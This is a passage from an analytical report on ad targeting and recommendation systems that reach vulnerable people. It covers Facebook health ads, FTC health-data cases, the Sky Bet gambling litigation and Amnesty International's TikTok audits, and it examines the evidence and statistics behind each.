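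In the same panel, a drug company advertised HIV treatment to people with inferred interests in homosexuality, World AIDS Day and the National AIDS Trust. Versions of these adverts appeared in one participant's feed more than 120 times in five months. The application opened Facebook automatically, so this counts what Facebook served, and the participant may have seen more or fewer. The company asked readers whether their "current HIV therapy" still met their needs. The Markup thought this wording broke Facebook's rule against adverts that imply the reader has a medical condition. Facebook did not reply to its questions.

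Facebook generally said, as it had in Joanna's case, that it did not use medical history to create interests. Novartis, which made several of the drugs in the American panel, said its goal was to "reach audiences where it matters" and that it followed the rules. Some patients may well have been glad to learn of a treatment. Kirsten Ostherr, who directs the Medical Futures Lab at Rice University, objected that the adverts exploited people in a vulnerable state who had found real help in online patient communities. She added that a colleague who glances at a screen full of lung-cancer adverts may guess the diagnosis.

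### What happened when Meta removed the categories

In December 2021 Meta announced that it would remove interests that people might find sensitive from its ad targeting options, including those related to health, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) gave "Lung cancer awareness", "World Diabetes Day" and "Chemotherapy" as examples. Most existing campaigns could keep using the old interests until 17 March 2022.

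The Markup had saved a list of sensitive interests in advance, and at the end of January it checked which ones advertisers could still select. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found that "Autism Awareness" had gone but "Epidemiology of autism" remained. "Diabetes mellitus awareness" had gone too, but the medical-device company Medtronic was advertising an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute". (Medtronic later said it had stopped using that interest.)

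Such replacements can work because their audiences overlap heavily with the removed ones. Before the change, 86% of users with an inferred interest in the Fox News presenter Jeanine Pirro also had one in the channel itself. An advertiser who could no longer select the channel could select Pirro instead and reach a possibly smaller audience drawn mostly from the old one. For "BET Hip Hop Awards" and the removed "BET" (Black Entertainment Television), the overlap was 99%. The Markup's article contains no overlap figure for sugar substitutes, which many healthy dieters also buy, so the health examples are less conclusive.

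Meta said the removal was ongoing and that it would delete more options as it found them. It deleted several after The Markup asked about them. But it can't easily delete every interest that correlates with an illness or identity, because ordinary tastes correlate with them too. A medical research group that recruits gay and bisexual men for studies switched its ad targeting from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race", and its recruitment held steady.

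Removing interests also does not change ad delivery, as the leukaemia appeal in Joanna's feed suggested. Facebook still has data that can be used to predict illness. The Markup cites university researchers who reported in 2019 that they could predict 21 health conditions from the language of people's Facebook status updates.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of how much advertisers and Facebook's delivery system each influence who sees real adverts. The researchers recorded the adverts that 132 American users each saw over three months, and classified more than 32,000 of them. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the adverts in categories that participants particularly disliked, so the delivery system probably explains the demographic differences in who saw that 22%.

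By contrast, advertisers tended to target adverts on sensitive subjects, such as weight loss, gambling and alcohol, much more narrowly than neutral adverts. They were still choosing audiences carefully themselves for the products most likely to hurt a vulnerable person. The study did not measure anyone's health or mood, so it can't show whether delivery steers such adverts towards people who are ill or depressed.

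The EU has since banned adverts that rely on profiling with special-category data, but checking compliance means looking beyond the interests that advertisers can select. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that the law requires, suggests that auditors often have not done so. It reports that YouTube's auditors noted that advertisers could not select sensitive categories, while Meta's auditor, EY, relied on a contract that made someone else responsible for the data in a campaign. Neither check would detect a delivery model that had learned to recognise ill people.

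### From a health app to an advertising platform

Platforms also receive health data from other companies, often through tracking pixels. When someone looks up a discount for a heart drug on GoodRx, an American website that compares medicine prices, a pixel on the page can send Facebook the drug's name. It can also send identifiers, such as an IP address and a cookie, that help Facebook find the visitor's account.

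In a phone app, a package of the platform's code called a software development kit does the same job. Instead of tracking its customers, a company can also upload their email addresses for Facebook to match to user accounts.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought cases over all these methods. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that GoodRx compiled lists in August 2019 of users who had bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease and high blood pressure. GoodRx allegedly uploaded their contact details to Facebook and showed them health-related adverts, despite having promised users that it would not share such information with advertisers. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had dealt with the problem about three years earlier.

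BetterHelp sells online therapy and asks new clients to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. The FTC alleged that the company gave clients' email addresses to Facebook, disclosed that these clients had been in therapy, and had Facebook build a lookalike audience from them. The FTC said this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers.

BetterHelp called its practices standard for the industry and admitted no wrongdoing. The 2023 order bars it from sharing health data for advertising, and it paid $7.8 million for refunds. About 800,000 people were eligible when the refunds began in 2024, or less than $10 each.

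The first case was against Flo Health, which makes a period and fertility tracker. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Flo had promised to keep users' health data private but had sent details such as a user's pregnancy to Facebook, Google and other companies through their software kits, without limiting what those companies could do with the information. Flo denied wrongdoing and paid nothing under the settlement, but it had to tell users what it had disclosed, instruct the recipients to destroy the data, and get consent before sharing health information again. FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, so they should bind the companies into the 2040s.

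Flo's users sued as well. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, while Meta went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California's privacy law by recording what users told the app. Meta called the claims false and said its terms forbid developers from sending it health information.

The FTC cases were about broken promises and missing consent, so the regulator did not have to show that any advert had harmed or even upset a user. They do show how the data travelled, which the evidence about Joanna did not. Other companies shared data in the same way. Tahir and Fondrie-Teitler (2023), in *Need to Get Plan B or an HIV Test Online?*, reported that twelve of the largest American drugstores had sent shoppers' sensitive health information to Facebook or other platforms. The Markup also found that Facebook received information when parents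 booked appointments for their children on the website of Nemours, a children's hospital group. Gambling companies use similar tools.

### Do vulnerable people get different adverts?

Bol and colleagues studied whether the people who might be easiest to influence see different commercial posts from those other people see. They asked 712 members of a Dutch research panel who had agreed to join a tracking project to install a browser plug-in that saved the Facebook posts they saw. A separate survey measured their trust in online companies, their digital skills and what they knew about personalised marketing.

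In January and February 2018, only 97 people were still producing Facebook data, and 80 of them had completed the survey. The researchers found 2,814 posts from companies and other organisations in these people's feeds and sorted them by sender into 20 industries. The health industry sent 62 of the posts, about 2%.

The links with age, sex, trust and poorer health mentioned earlier are all based on those few posts. The odds of seeing at least one health post in the two months rose by about 8% with each year of age. The odds for women were roughly 18 times those for men, but with so few participants the true figure could be from about twice to a hundred times or more. The researchers tested the link with poor health only after seeing the other results, and its margin of error nearly includes no effect.

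The number of tests is also a problem. The team ran 20 statistical models, one for each industry, and each tested eight user characteristics, for 160 tests in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight links would appear by chance alone, and the researchers found eight. Three of those were in the health model, which is a weak reason to take health more seriously than the other industries.

The results also did not show companies targeting the people who understand the system least. Digital skills and knowledge of personalised marketing had no significant link with any industry's posts, and neither did income. Bol and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect real effects.

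"Targeted" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured, because they could not tell whether a company had paid for a post, a friend had shared it or the user had chosen to follow the page. One of the 62 health posts was about a creature that can regenerate its brain and resist cancer, and the user may well have seen it because they followed a science page. People in poor health also search for health information more often, so users' own behaviour may explain some of the pattern. The study makes a link between poor health and health marketing plausible, but it provides little evidence of the link's size and none on whether the posts took advantage of anyone.

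### O'Carroll v Meta

Tanya O'Carroll, a British human-rights campaigner, found out that she was pregnant in 2017. Within weeks, before she had told people in her private life, Facebook was showing her adverts about babies and motherhood. In 2022 she sued Meta in the High Court in London, in a case that did not require her to prove that an advert had exploited her.

Her case rested on a right in British data-protection law to object to the use of personal data for direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. A company must stop using a person's data for direct marketing if they object, whereas it can refuse objections to most other uses if its reasons are strong enough. The dispute was therefore about whether personalised adverts on Facebook count as direct marketing. Meta argued that they do not, because advertisers reach groups of at least 100 people rather than individuals.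 The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, sided with O'Carroll.

Meta's argument is odd because, although the advertiser may describe a large group, Meta uses each individual's data in its auction to select who sees the advert. The parties settled in March 2025, just before the trial, so no judge ruled on the point. Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's personal data for direct marketing, but said it fundamentally disagreed with her claims and that no business should have to give away its services.

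The settlement protects only O'Carroll, and other courts do not have to follow it. But it may encourage other British users to object, and they can cite the regulator's view. In September 2025 Meta announced a subscription without adverts for users in Britain, which costs £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 through a phone app. Meta said it would not use subscribers' data for advertising. Adults who don't pay continue to see personalised adverts.

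The right O'Carroll relied on is free to exercise, so it is debatable whether Meta can charge people for much the same result. The subscription also covers only adverts, so a British user with Joanna's history could pay to stop seeing appeals for sick children, and Facebook could still recommend posts about sudden deaths.

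## Gambling companies that profile customers who lose

The right that O'Carroll relied on only helps people who want the marketing to stop, and a compulsive gambler may welcome a free bet. The betting company records his every deposit, stake and loss, and can use this data either to persuade him to bet more or to detect that he can't stop. Sky Bet, one of Britain's largest betting brands, did some of both, and a former customer took it to court.

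### What the files contained

A former Sky Bet customer used the same right of access as Joanna, with more success. According to Jordan News' *What a gambling app knows about you*, a reprint of a New York Times report, he received a file listing his bank accounts, debts and mortgage, down to the monthly payments, with a loan default in bold. He also received a spreadsheet of nearly 19,000 fields from a company called Iovation.

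Iovation's 19,000 fields on him included identification numbers for the devices he had used to deposit money and details of the networks they were on. Companies keep this sort of log to catch fraud, so the number is probably less alarming than it sounds, and it does not mean that Iovation had worked out 19,000 things about him. A few other entries in gamblers' files were more revealing. The Christian Institute's *Gambling firms use data harvesters to target addicts* says the BBC saw records showing that one customer chased his losses, meaning that he kept betting to win back what he had lost, and what percentage of Sky Bet's emails he opened.

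Clean Up Gambling, a British campaign group, commissioned a fuller investigation from the Austrian research group Cracked Labs and the data-rights agency AWO. *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022) traced data flowing between Sky Bet and companies including Adobe, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the credit agency TransUnion, which owns Iovation and Signal. Signal, a marketing-data company, kept 186 attributes on one person, according to Clean Up Gambling's complaint as reported in *ICO probes Sky Bet as odds lower on sector data abuse* (Decision Marketing). *Gambling with Our Privacy* (Moody, 2022) quotes the investigation on the profiling, which included scores for a customer's value, his responsiveness to promotions, the share of his betting that went to Sky Bet, and the margin to be made by winning him back.

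The win-back figure is the most troubling of these because a gambler who has stopped, unlike most lapsed shop customers, may be recovering. A model that estimates the profit from his return doesn't distinguish recovering gamblers from other lapsed customers unless someone has built it to.

Christl concluded that such profiles contain signs of addiction that companies can use to target the most vulnerable people. The files are better evidence of what information the companies held than of how Sky Bet used it. Flutter, Sky Bet's owner, replied that it had no access to gamblers' wider financial data when it created profiles, and that it used third parties to steer sponsored social media adverts away from vulnerable customers. TransUnion said it complied with data-protection law and that gambling companies used its services for purposes such as detecting fraud and money laundering.

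### The regulator's reprimand and the Meta pixel

Clean Up Gambling took the findings to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which announced an investigation in August 2022, according to Marketing Beat's *Data regulator to investigate Sky Bet's ad tracking* (2022). In September 2024 the ICO issued Sky Bet a reprimand, which carries no fine, for sharing people's data with advertising companies through cookies without their consent.

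Cracked Labs goes too far in presenting the reprimand as confirmation of its findings. The breach lasted seven weeks in early 2023, a year after the investigation came out. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the ICO found no evidence that Sky Bet had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, which leaves the by-product explanation open.

In February 2025 the Observer newspaper reported that it had tested 150 other gambling sites and that 52 of them sent visitors' data to Meta through a tracking pixel as soon as the page loaded, before the visitor had accepted or refused anything. A single visit reveals little, because most people who visit a casino's website do not have a gambling problem. Repeated visits at four in the morning would reveal more, and a visitor who was given no working way to refuse could not have kept that data from Meta.

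### RTM's two years with Sky Bet

The courts call the claimant RTM to protect his identity. He sued Bonne Terre and Hestview, the two companies that trade as Sky Betting and Gaming, over events between 2017 and early 2019. He had lost about £45,000 with Sky Bet over a decade, according to SBC News (2025), but time limits kept the earlier years out of the claim.

Sky Bet began sending him direct marketing on 28 July 2017. The emails arrived twice a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), and The Guardian reported more than 1,300 in total. The emails offered bonuses and new products, or reminded him how much he could have won.

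Sky Bet held around 500 behavioural data points on each customer at any one time and updated them continuously. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes a Sky Bet model that predicted which customers who bet before a match would also bet during it, so that the marketing team could encourage them to. Another model predicted which bingo players would take up side games. A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them. The team monitored how customers responded and adjusted its campaigns, a process that the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

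The models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. Sky Bet also had a system for suppressing marketing to people at risk, but it never stopped the marketing sent to him. The judge found that the system's financial triggers were set too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even while he was spending all the money he could get. Sky Bet's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive high-value customers might also be those most at risk. The two groups can overlap because a betting company makes money when customers lose, and people who can't stop gambling lose a lot.

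### Can a compulsive gambler consent?

British law requires consent for advertising cookies and, in most cases, for marketing emails. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it obtained it. RTM took three steps that Sky Bet treated as consent. The table draws on the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), which also sets out the High Court's reasoning.

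| Date | What happened | High Court, January 2025 | Court of Appeal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner | He had not given his mind to it | Noted that Sky Bet accepts its cookie process then was inadequate |
| 26 July 2017 | Sky Bet recorded that he had opted in to marketing | He probably did something, but what he did was unclear | He most likely ticked a box; left open whether this was valid consent |
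| 6 April 2018 | Sky Bet's records show him ticking boxes to accept new terms and a privacy notice, and keeping his marketing preferences | The process was reasonably robust for most customers, but not enough for him | Left open |

RTM's case was that he believed he had turned marketing off, he did not remember turning it on, and Sky Bet had never properly explained how he was supposed to have agreed to it. The judge, not RTM, introduced the idea that his addiction had undermined his consent.

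Collins Rice began by taking the purpose of the rules to be protecting people's control over their own data. She then considered what RTM had understood and wanted, whether he had made his decisions about consent freely, and what evidence Sky Bet had of either. Most people tick the box without reading the terms, and she accepted that the law can hold them to it because not reading is their own free choice. But RTM may have ticked the boxes simply because they stood between him and the next bet, in which case his failure to read the terms was part of his compulsion to gamble.

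She therefore held that he had not consented freely enough, and that the cookies, the marketing and the profiling behind it were all unlawful. She thought it might be "a fine balance", limited the ruling to the facts of his case and left compensation for later. She called the profiling "parasitic", a word repeated in headlines, in the legal sense that it depended on the data collection and the marketing and had no separate justification. Sky Bet told SBC News that it fundamentally disagreed and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

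### The appeal

In April 2026 three Court of Appeal judges unanimously overturned the decision. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that the test for consent is objective. A court considers what the customer did, what the company told him, and whether the relationship between companies and customers of that kind left him a real choice. It does not consider his state of mind or whether he was vulnerable.

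Warby's textual argument is strong, because the legislation defines consent as an "indication" given by a clear act, which other people can observe. His practical argument is that under the High Court's test no company could be sure it had consent, however good its forms. If a customer clicked "accept" because a blackmailer had told him to, the company would have broken the law with no way of knowing. Warby also pointed out that the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, including irrational ones. The High Court had found that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it.

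The blackmail example fits Sky Bet less well than it fits an ordinary shop. A shop could not tell that a customer was being blackmailed, but Sky Bet had detailed records of RTM's gambling and a department that studied such records. The ICO and, more surprisingly, Sky Bet proposed an exception for cases where a company knows, or ought to know, that a customer has a gambling problem. The court rejected it because judges would have had to investigate the customer's state of mind and then the company's, and Warby could not see how a company's knowledge could determine whether a customer had consented.

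He suggested that such knowledge might matter under the GDPR's separate requirement that companies use personal data fairly. It might be unfair to go on processing someone's data when the company knew or should have known that he could not choose freely. *Clarifying consent on cookies*, by Leiu, Corner and Mant, draws the same lesson for companies. The fairness requirement seems to fit the problem better, because what went wrong had more to do with Sky Bet's conduct than with the way RTM ticked a box. The words "should have known" are also important, because if companies answered only for what they actually knew, their safest policy would be not to look for addicted customers.

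The court also corrected the High Court on where the profiles came from. There was no evidence that Sky Bet had used cookies to create or target the emails RTM complained about. Its profiles came mainly from customers' transactions, and it used cookies to serve adverts on other websites and social media. A ban on tracking across the web would therefore have made little difference to RTM's emails.

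RTM appealed again, and the justices granted permission in part on 28 September 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The case summary lists three questions, one on whether consent has a subjective element and two on procedure, but doesn't specify which will go ahead. Until the Supreme Court rules, the objective test is the law in England and Wales. The courts have not finally decided whether Sky Bet treated RTM lawfully. His claims that it used his data unfairly, and that the data was special-category data because it revealed an addiction, remain open. The courts have also not yet decided whether the emails made him gamble more, which he would have to prove to recover his losses.

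### The same data as protection

The gambling industry has long argued that tracking makes online betting safer than it looks, because a company can spot a problem in the data that a cashier in a betting shop would miss. PwC (2017) analysed the accounts of about 10,000 online gamblers and concluded that companies could accurately detect problem gamblers using 22 markers in data they already held. Problem gamblers were more likely to bet between midnight and 4 a.m., and they bet £98 on average, compared with £14 for others, according to the Racing Post.

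Sky Bet was one of the four companies whose customers took part. PwC published its report in August 2017, within weeks of the first marketing email to RTM. Sky Bet eventually suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026), but by then the marketing had run for well over a year.

DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* quotes Sky Bet's head of data science, James Waterhouse, saying that the company had put significant time into identifying customers who needed help. This is difficult because any such model makes mistakes and problem gamblers are rare. DataIQ puts them at about 0.5% of people who gamble in England, or 50 in every 10,000 customers. Among those 10,000, a model that caught 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would find 40 problem gamblers and flag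 995 other people.

Closing all 1,035 accounts would be hard to defend, but the 995 would lose very little if the company only stopped sending them free bets. It could therefore justify suppressing marketing on much weaker evidence than it would need to close an account. The company would bear most of the cost, because the customers a risk model flags are likely to include many of its heaviest bettors. Sky Bet seems to have set its triggers with the opposite priority.

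A trigger set in pounds also misses people like RTM, since a loss that a wealthy customer barely notices can ruin a poor one. To account for this, a company needs to know about its customers' finances. TransUnion (2024) sells gambling companies this information, including up-to-date data on a player's "financial stress" and a classification of postcodes by deprivation. Flutter's assurance that it did not use wider financial data in its profiles is reassuring on privacy, but it also helps explain how a company could mistake a man spending money he did not have for a valuable customer. Better protection may well require more intrusive data, and customers would then have to trust the company not to use it for marketing.

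Since 2023 the Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies in Britain, has required them to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm and to stop offering them new bonuses. RTM needed this rule, although its effect depends largely on what each company counts as a strong sign. Since May 2025 customers must also opt in separately for each type of gambling and each channel, such as email or text message, before companies can send them marketing. This should help people who never wanted the offers, but it would probably have done less for RTM, who ticked the boxes put in front of him.

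In 2022 the Gambling Commission fined Sky Bet £1.17 million for emailing a free-spins offer to more than 41,000 people who had formally excluded themselves from its gambling products, a failure that had nothing to do with prediction. Advisers to the Commission have recommended requiring companies to report every year on their progress in directing adverts, free bets and bonuses away from people at risk. Figures on how many high-value customers also had high risk scores, and how many of those still received offers, would be a far better test of the industry's argument than one man's emails.

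## Sadness and suicide videos on TikTok: the Amnesty International tests

Joanna and RTM were real customers with long histories, so nobody could check what Facebook or Sky Bet would have sent them if they had behaved differently. A sock-puppet audit can make this kind of comparison by giving one account an interest in sad videos and another an interest in puppies.

The human-rights organisation Amnesty International has tested TikTok twice, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the youngest users the main app normally accepts. *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) covered Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) covered France, where the DSA had applied to TikTok for about two years.

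### The automated accounts of 2023

In 2023, Amnesty International worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American project that builds tools for studying platforms, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms. They set up 40 automated accounts, 20 in the United States and 20 that appeared to be in Kenya. Each account scrolled through TikTok's "For You" feed for just under an hour a day for ten days. TikTok's default daily limit for under-18s is an hour, though teenagers can extend it.

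The accounts never searched, liked, commented or followed anyone, because the researchers did not want to help spread harmful videos to other users. They showed interest only by watching a video twice if its description contained a term from a prepared list, and they skipped everything else. The researchers used 150 mental health terms, a subset of 64 that usually accompanied depressive or self-harm videos, and 480 general terms on subjects such as pets and travel. They then divided the accounts into four groups.

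| What the accounts watched twice | Share of recommended videos with a mental-health term |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 40–55% at the peak in the US, between days five and eight |
| Mental health at first, then only the 64 more depressive terms | A similar peak in the US, then a decline |
| Mental health and general interests | Under 1% in the US, 0.4–1.4% in Kenya |
| General interests only | 2–4% in three of the five US accounts, 0.6–0.7% in Kenya |

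TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before their tests finished, possibly because they used a virtual private network to appear to be in Kenya. The researchers left these out, so the results come from 31 accounts.

The accounts with only general interests served as controls. TikTok showed them few mental-health videos, so the 40–55% was not typical of what it showed 13-year-olds that week. Panoptykon had no such comparison for Joanna's 56%.

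The accounts with mixed interests complicate Amnesty's case, because they also watched mental-health videos twice, yet their feeds stayed almost free of the theme. Amnesty International suggests this happened because their general terms outnumbered the mental-health terms by three to one and TikTok probably has far more videos on general subjects. A teenager who watches some sad videos among many others may therefore never enter a rabbit hole. A teenager who skips everything else would be the most exposed, and losing interest in other things is a common symptom of depression.

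The accounts that switched to the shorter list of 64 more depressive terms did not find steadily darker videos. In four of the five American accounts, fewer than 1% of recommendations matched that list, both before and after the switch. The accounts had few matching videos left to watch twice, and the theme faded from their recommendations.

Accounts with identical instructions could also get quite different feeds. Five American accounts followed the full mental-health list throughout. Four of them had days when more than 60% of their recommendations carried a listed term, while the fifth stayed below 45%. Some accounts reached their first peak after 500 or 600 videos and others after 1,500 to 2,000. Amnesty considered the sample too small for statistical tests, so it only described the figures.

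### What counted as potentially harmful

Hashtags only roughly indicate what a video contains, and the researchers had used the same terms to steer the accounts and to measure the result, so they labelled 540 videos by hand. The videos came from four of the accounts with a mental-health interest, on days one, six and ten. Three reviewers judged each video separately, and the majority view determined its label. The share classed as potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth.

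Across all three days, 147 of the 540 videos were in this class. In 68 of them, people spoke about their anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 23 showed someone in distress. Twenty videos, just under 4% of the sample, glamorised or trivialised depression, self-harm or suicide, encouraged or explained self-harm or suicide, or mentioned plans for either.

Nearly half of the "potentially harmful" videos would therefore be unobjectionable on their own, and some might comfort a lonely viewer. Amnesty worries about the effect on a struggling teenager who sees dozens of them in a row. The concern is reasonable, but the test measured only how many such videos TikTok recommended, so the label is not a finding that they did harm.

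The study's best-known claim is that after five to six hours, almost one in two videos were related to mental health and potentially harmful. When reviewers labelled videos by hand, they classed 62% of those with a listed term as potentially harmful, and 18% of those without one. At those rates, if half of the videos in a feed had a listed term, 40% of the feed would be potentially harmful (0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 18%). The actual share for those hours was therefore probably closer to two in five, although the rates come from only four accounts.

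### Three accounts run by hand

The researchers also ran three accounts manually for about an hour each. They watched any video related to sadness or mental health two or three times.

- **Philippines:** a video of a distressed boy appeared after 67 seconds. From the twelfth minute, 58% of recommendations concerned anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide.
- **United States:** the fourth video was about emotional pain. From the 20th video, less than three minutes in, 57% related to mental health. At least nine posts in the hour romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.
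- **Kenya:** the first video about someone's mental-health struggles appeared after three minutes. The feed took 20 minutes to narrow, but 72% of the videos in the next 40 minutes were about such struggles.

*TikTok's Role in Youth Mental Health* (AI Forensics, 2023) mentions the 40 automated accounts but gives figures only from the three manual ones. The 72% describes 40 minutes of one feed, but a reader could easily take it for an average across 40 accounts. The two organisations' counts are compatible, since they set up 40 automated accounts, analysed 31 of them and ran three more by hand. The Philippines had only a manual account.

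The manually run feeds narrowed in about 20 minutes or less, whereas the automated ones took four to five hours. The automated accounts reacted only to written descriptions, while a person can recognise a sad video from its music or on-screen text. Amnesty International noticed that some of the most extreme videos had no hashtags and seemed to be connected by a shared sound. The automated accounts would have skipped those videos, and TikTok would have treated the skips as a lack of interest.

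### France in 2025

In July and August 2025 Amnesty set up three more manual accounts, two registered to girls in France and one to a boy. In hour-long sessions on different days, a researcher again watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest.

| Time on TikTok | What the feeds contained |
|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Sad or disillusioned videos in all three feeds, before the researcher had signalled any interest |
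| 15–20 minutes | Almost only videos related to mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive |
| Within 45 minutes | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts in two feeds |
| Within 3 hours | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts in all three feeds |
| Third or fourth hour | Videos stating or alluding to suicide methods in both girls' feeds |

One of the girls' accounts also received two videos about a suicide challenge that French media had reported on in 2022. TikTok denied at the time that such videos existed on the platform. Amnesty International found no sign in any of the three feeds that TikTok was mixing in videos on other subjects to break up the theme, which the company says it does.

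These accounts show what TikTok could recommend to a 13-year-old in France that summer. All three had the same habits, so the researchers added an automated test to see how the recommendations depended on those habits.

### Copying a watch history

Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapieżyński of Northeastern University helped with the automated test. They used a technique called cloning, in which a new account repeats the viewing of an old one. Sapieżyński was also Panoptykon's partner in the Facebook studies.

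The researchers exported the history of one manual account from TikTok. It listed each video the account had received, and they used the gap before the next video to estimate how long the researcher had watched. They then created a new French account for a 13-year-old and had a phone play the same videos for the same lengths of time. After waiting 30 minutes for TikTok to update its model of the user, they collected recommendations eight at a time until they had 201. They sent TikTok no information about watching or skipping while they did this, so collecting the recommendations should not have changed them. They then deleted the app's data, changed the phone's advertising identifier and repeated the process with another new account.

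The researchers copied five portions of the history, containing the first 150, 200, 250, 300 and 393 videos. They gave each portion to two accounts, which together received 402 recommendations. TikTok's records later listed only 132, 181, 217, 266 and 355 of the copied videos, respectively, and the researchers counted only those as watched.

Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds* refers to ten automated accounts, while Amnesty refers to 12. Five portions of the test with two accounts each make ten, and the other two are presumably the baseline accounts, which watched only harmless videos.

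Cloning gives accounts the same history, so if they then behave differently, a difference between their feeds can be attributed to the behaviour. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) developed the technique further and reported no detectable difference in how TikTok treated copied accounts. In the French test, the accounts differed mainly in how much of the history they received.

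### How much TikTok amplified sadness

Reviewers labelled the recommended videos, and Amnesty counted a video as sad or depressive only if they agreed. When watched videos of this kind made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad or depressive. When they made up 7.6% of the history, 16% of the recommendations were of this kind. The share of such videos was therefore about 2.7 times as high in the recommendations as in the history in the first case, and 2.1 times as high in the second.

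To show the uncertainty, Amnesty used Agresti–Coull intervals, a standard method for percentages. The method adds a few imaginary observations, half of them sad, before calculating the margin of error. For 95% confidence it adds 3.84 videos to the total and 1.92 to the sad ones. Thirteen per cent of 402 is about 52 videos, so:

adjusted share = (52 + 1.92) / (402 + 3.84) = 13.3%

margin = 1.96 × √(0.133 × 0.867 / 405.84) = 3.3 percentage points

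The interval for 13% is about 10% to 17%, well above 4.9%. The interval for 16%, calculated the same way, is about 13% to 20%. The intervals overlap considerably, so the rise from 13% to 16% could be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the 402 videos were independent draws, but they came from two accounts, and TikTok chose all 201 videos for each account using a single estimate of that user's taste. Suppose one account received 18 sad videos (9%) and the other 34 (17%). The total would still be 52 out of 402, but the evidence would consist of two quite different feeds, and a third might have shown 5% or 25%.

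A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos per account and ρ measures how much more alike videos within a feed are than videos from different feeds. With 201 videos per account and a hypothetical ρ of just 0.01, the divisor is 3. The 402 videos would count as about 134 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 8% to 20%. The whole interval would still be above 4.9%, but two accounts are far too few to estimate ρ.

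All five portions also came from one person's viewing, and the longer ones contained the shorter ones. Longer portions gave TikTok more sad videos but also more information of every kind, and either could explain a rise across the five points. Copying histories of equal length with different shares of sad videos would have separated the two effects.

The 4.9% may also understate the preference for sad videos, because it is a share of videos, not of viewing time. Amnesty counted a video as watched only if the account had spent more than 1.75 times the video's length on it. A 20-second video watched twice adds 40 seconds of viewing time, while a skipped one might add a second. A system that measures interest by watch time would have recorded a much stronger preference than the 4.9% suggests.

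### The diagonal line and the baseline

Amnesty International's graphs plot a theme's share of the copied history on the horizontal axis and its share of the recommendations on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two shares are equal. Amnesty calls a point above the line "over-emphasis" and a point below it "under-emphasis". The results for sad videos lie above the line, meaning that these videos made up a larger share of the recommendations than of the copied history.

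The diagonal is easy to understand, but it is a poor test of personalisation because a neutral system would not necessarily return the same mix of videos the user had watched. TikTok also recommends videos that are popular with users in general. All three manual accounts received sad videos before showing any interest in them, so an ordinary feed contains some.

Suppose 6% of the videos TikTok shows to any new French 13-year-old are sad. An account that had watched none would still get 6% and lie above the diagonal, even though TikTok had not personalised its feed. An account that got 13% would be getting about twice the ordinary share, whatever it had watched before. If the ordinary share were 12%, a result of 13% would be almost no evidence of personalisation.

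The relevant comparison is therefore with the baseline accounts, which show roughly what TikTok recommends when the user has not watched sad videos. Amnesty plotted the baseline on its graphs but used the diagonal for its headline claim that TikTok more than doubled the share of sad videos.

Kaplan and colleagues took more care over this in their later work. They ran two kinds of baseline account at the same time as the test accounts: a new account, and a copied account that had received as many videos but skipped them all. The copied account controls for the effect of having used TikTok for a while, and running all the accounts at once controls for day-to-day changes in what is popular.

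### A weaker result for self-harm

Amnesty International found that TikTok personalised feeds less for videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts than for sad videos. Accounts that had watched more of the self-harm and suicide videos still received somewhat more of them.

An account below the diagonal on Amnesty's graph received a smaller share of self-harm videos than its history contained, but that share could still be well above the baseline. If an ordinary feed contained 0.5% self-harm videos and an account whose history contained 6% received 3%, the graph would show under-emphasis even though the user received six times the ordinary amount. The weaker result for self-harm videos could mean that TikTok moderates them more effectively, or that there are fewer of them to recommend.

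The self-harm videos also had fewer views, likes and comments than the harmless ones, and the sad videos had fewer views and comments. This suggests that TikTok did not show them to the accounts simply because they were popular, which supports Amnesty's view that personalisation was responsible.

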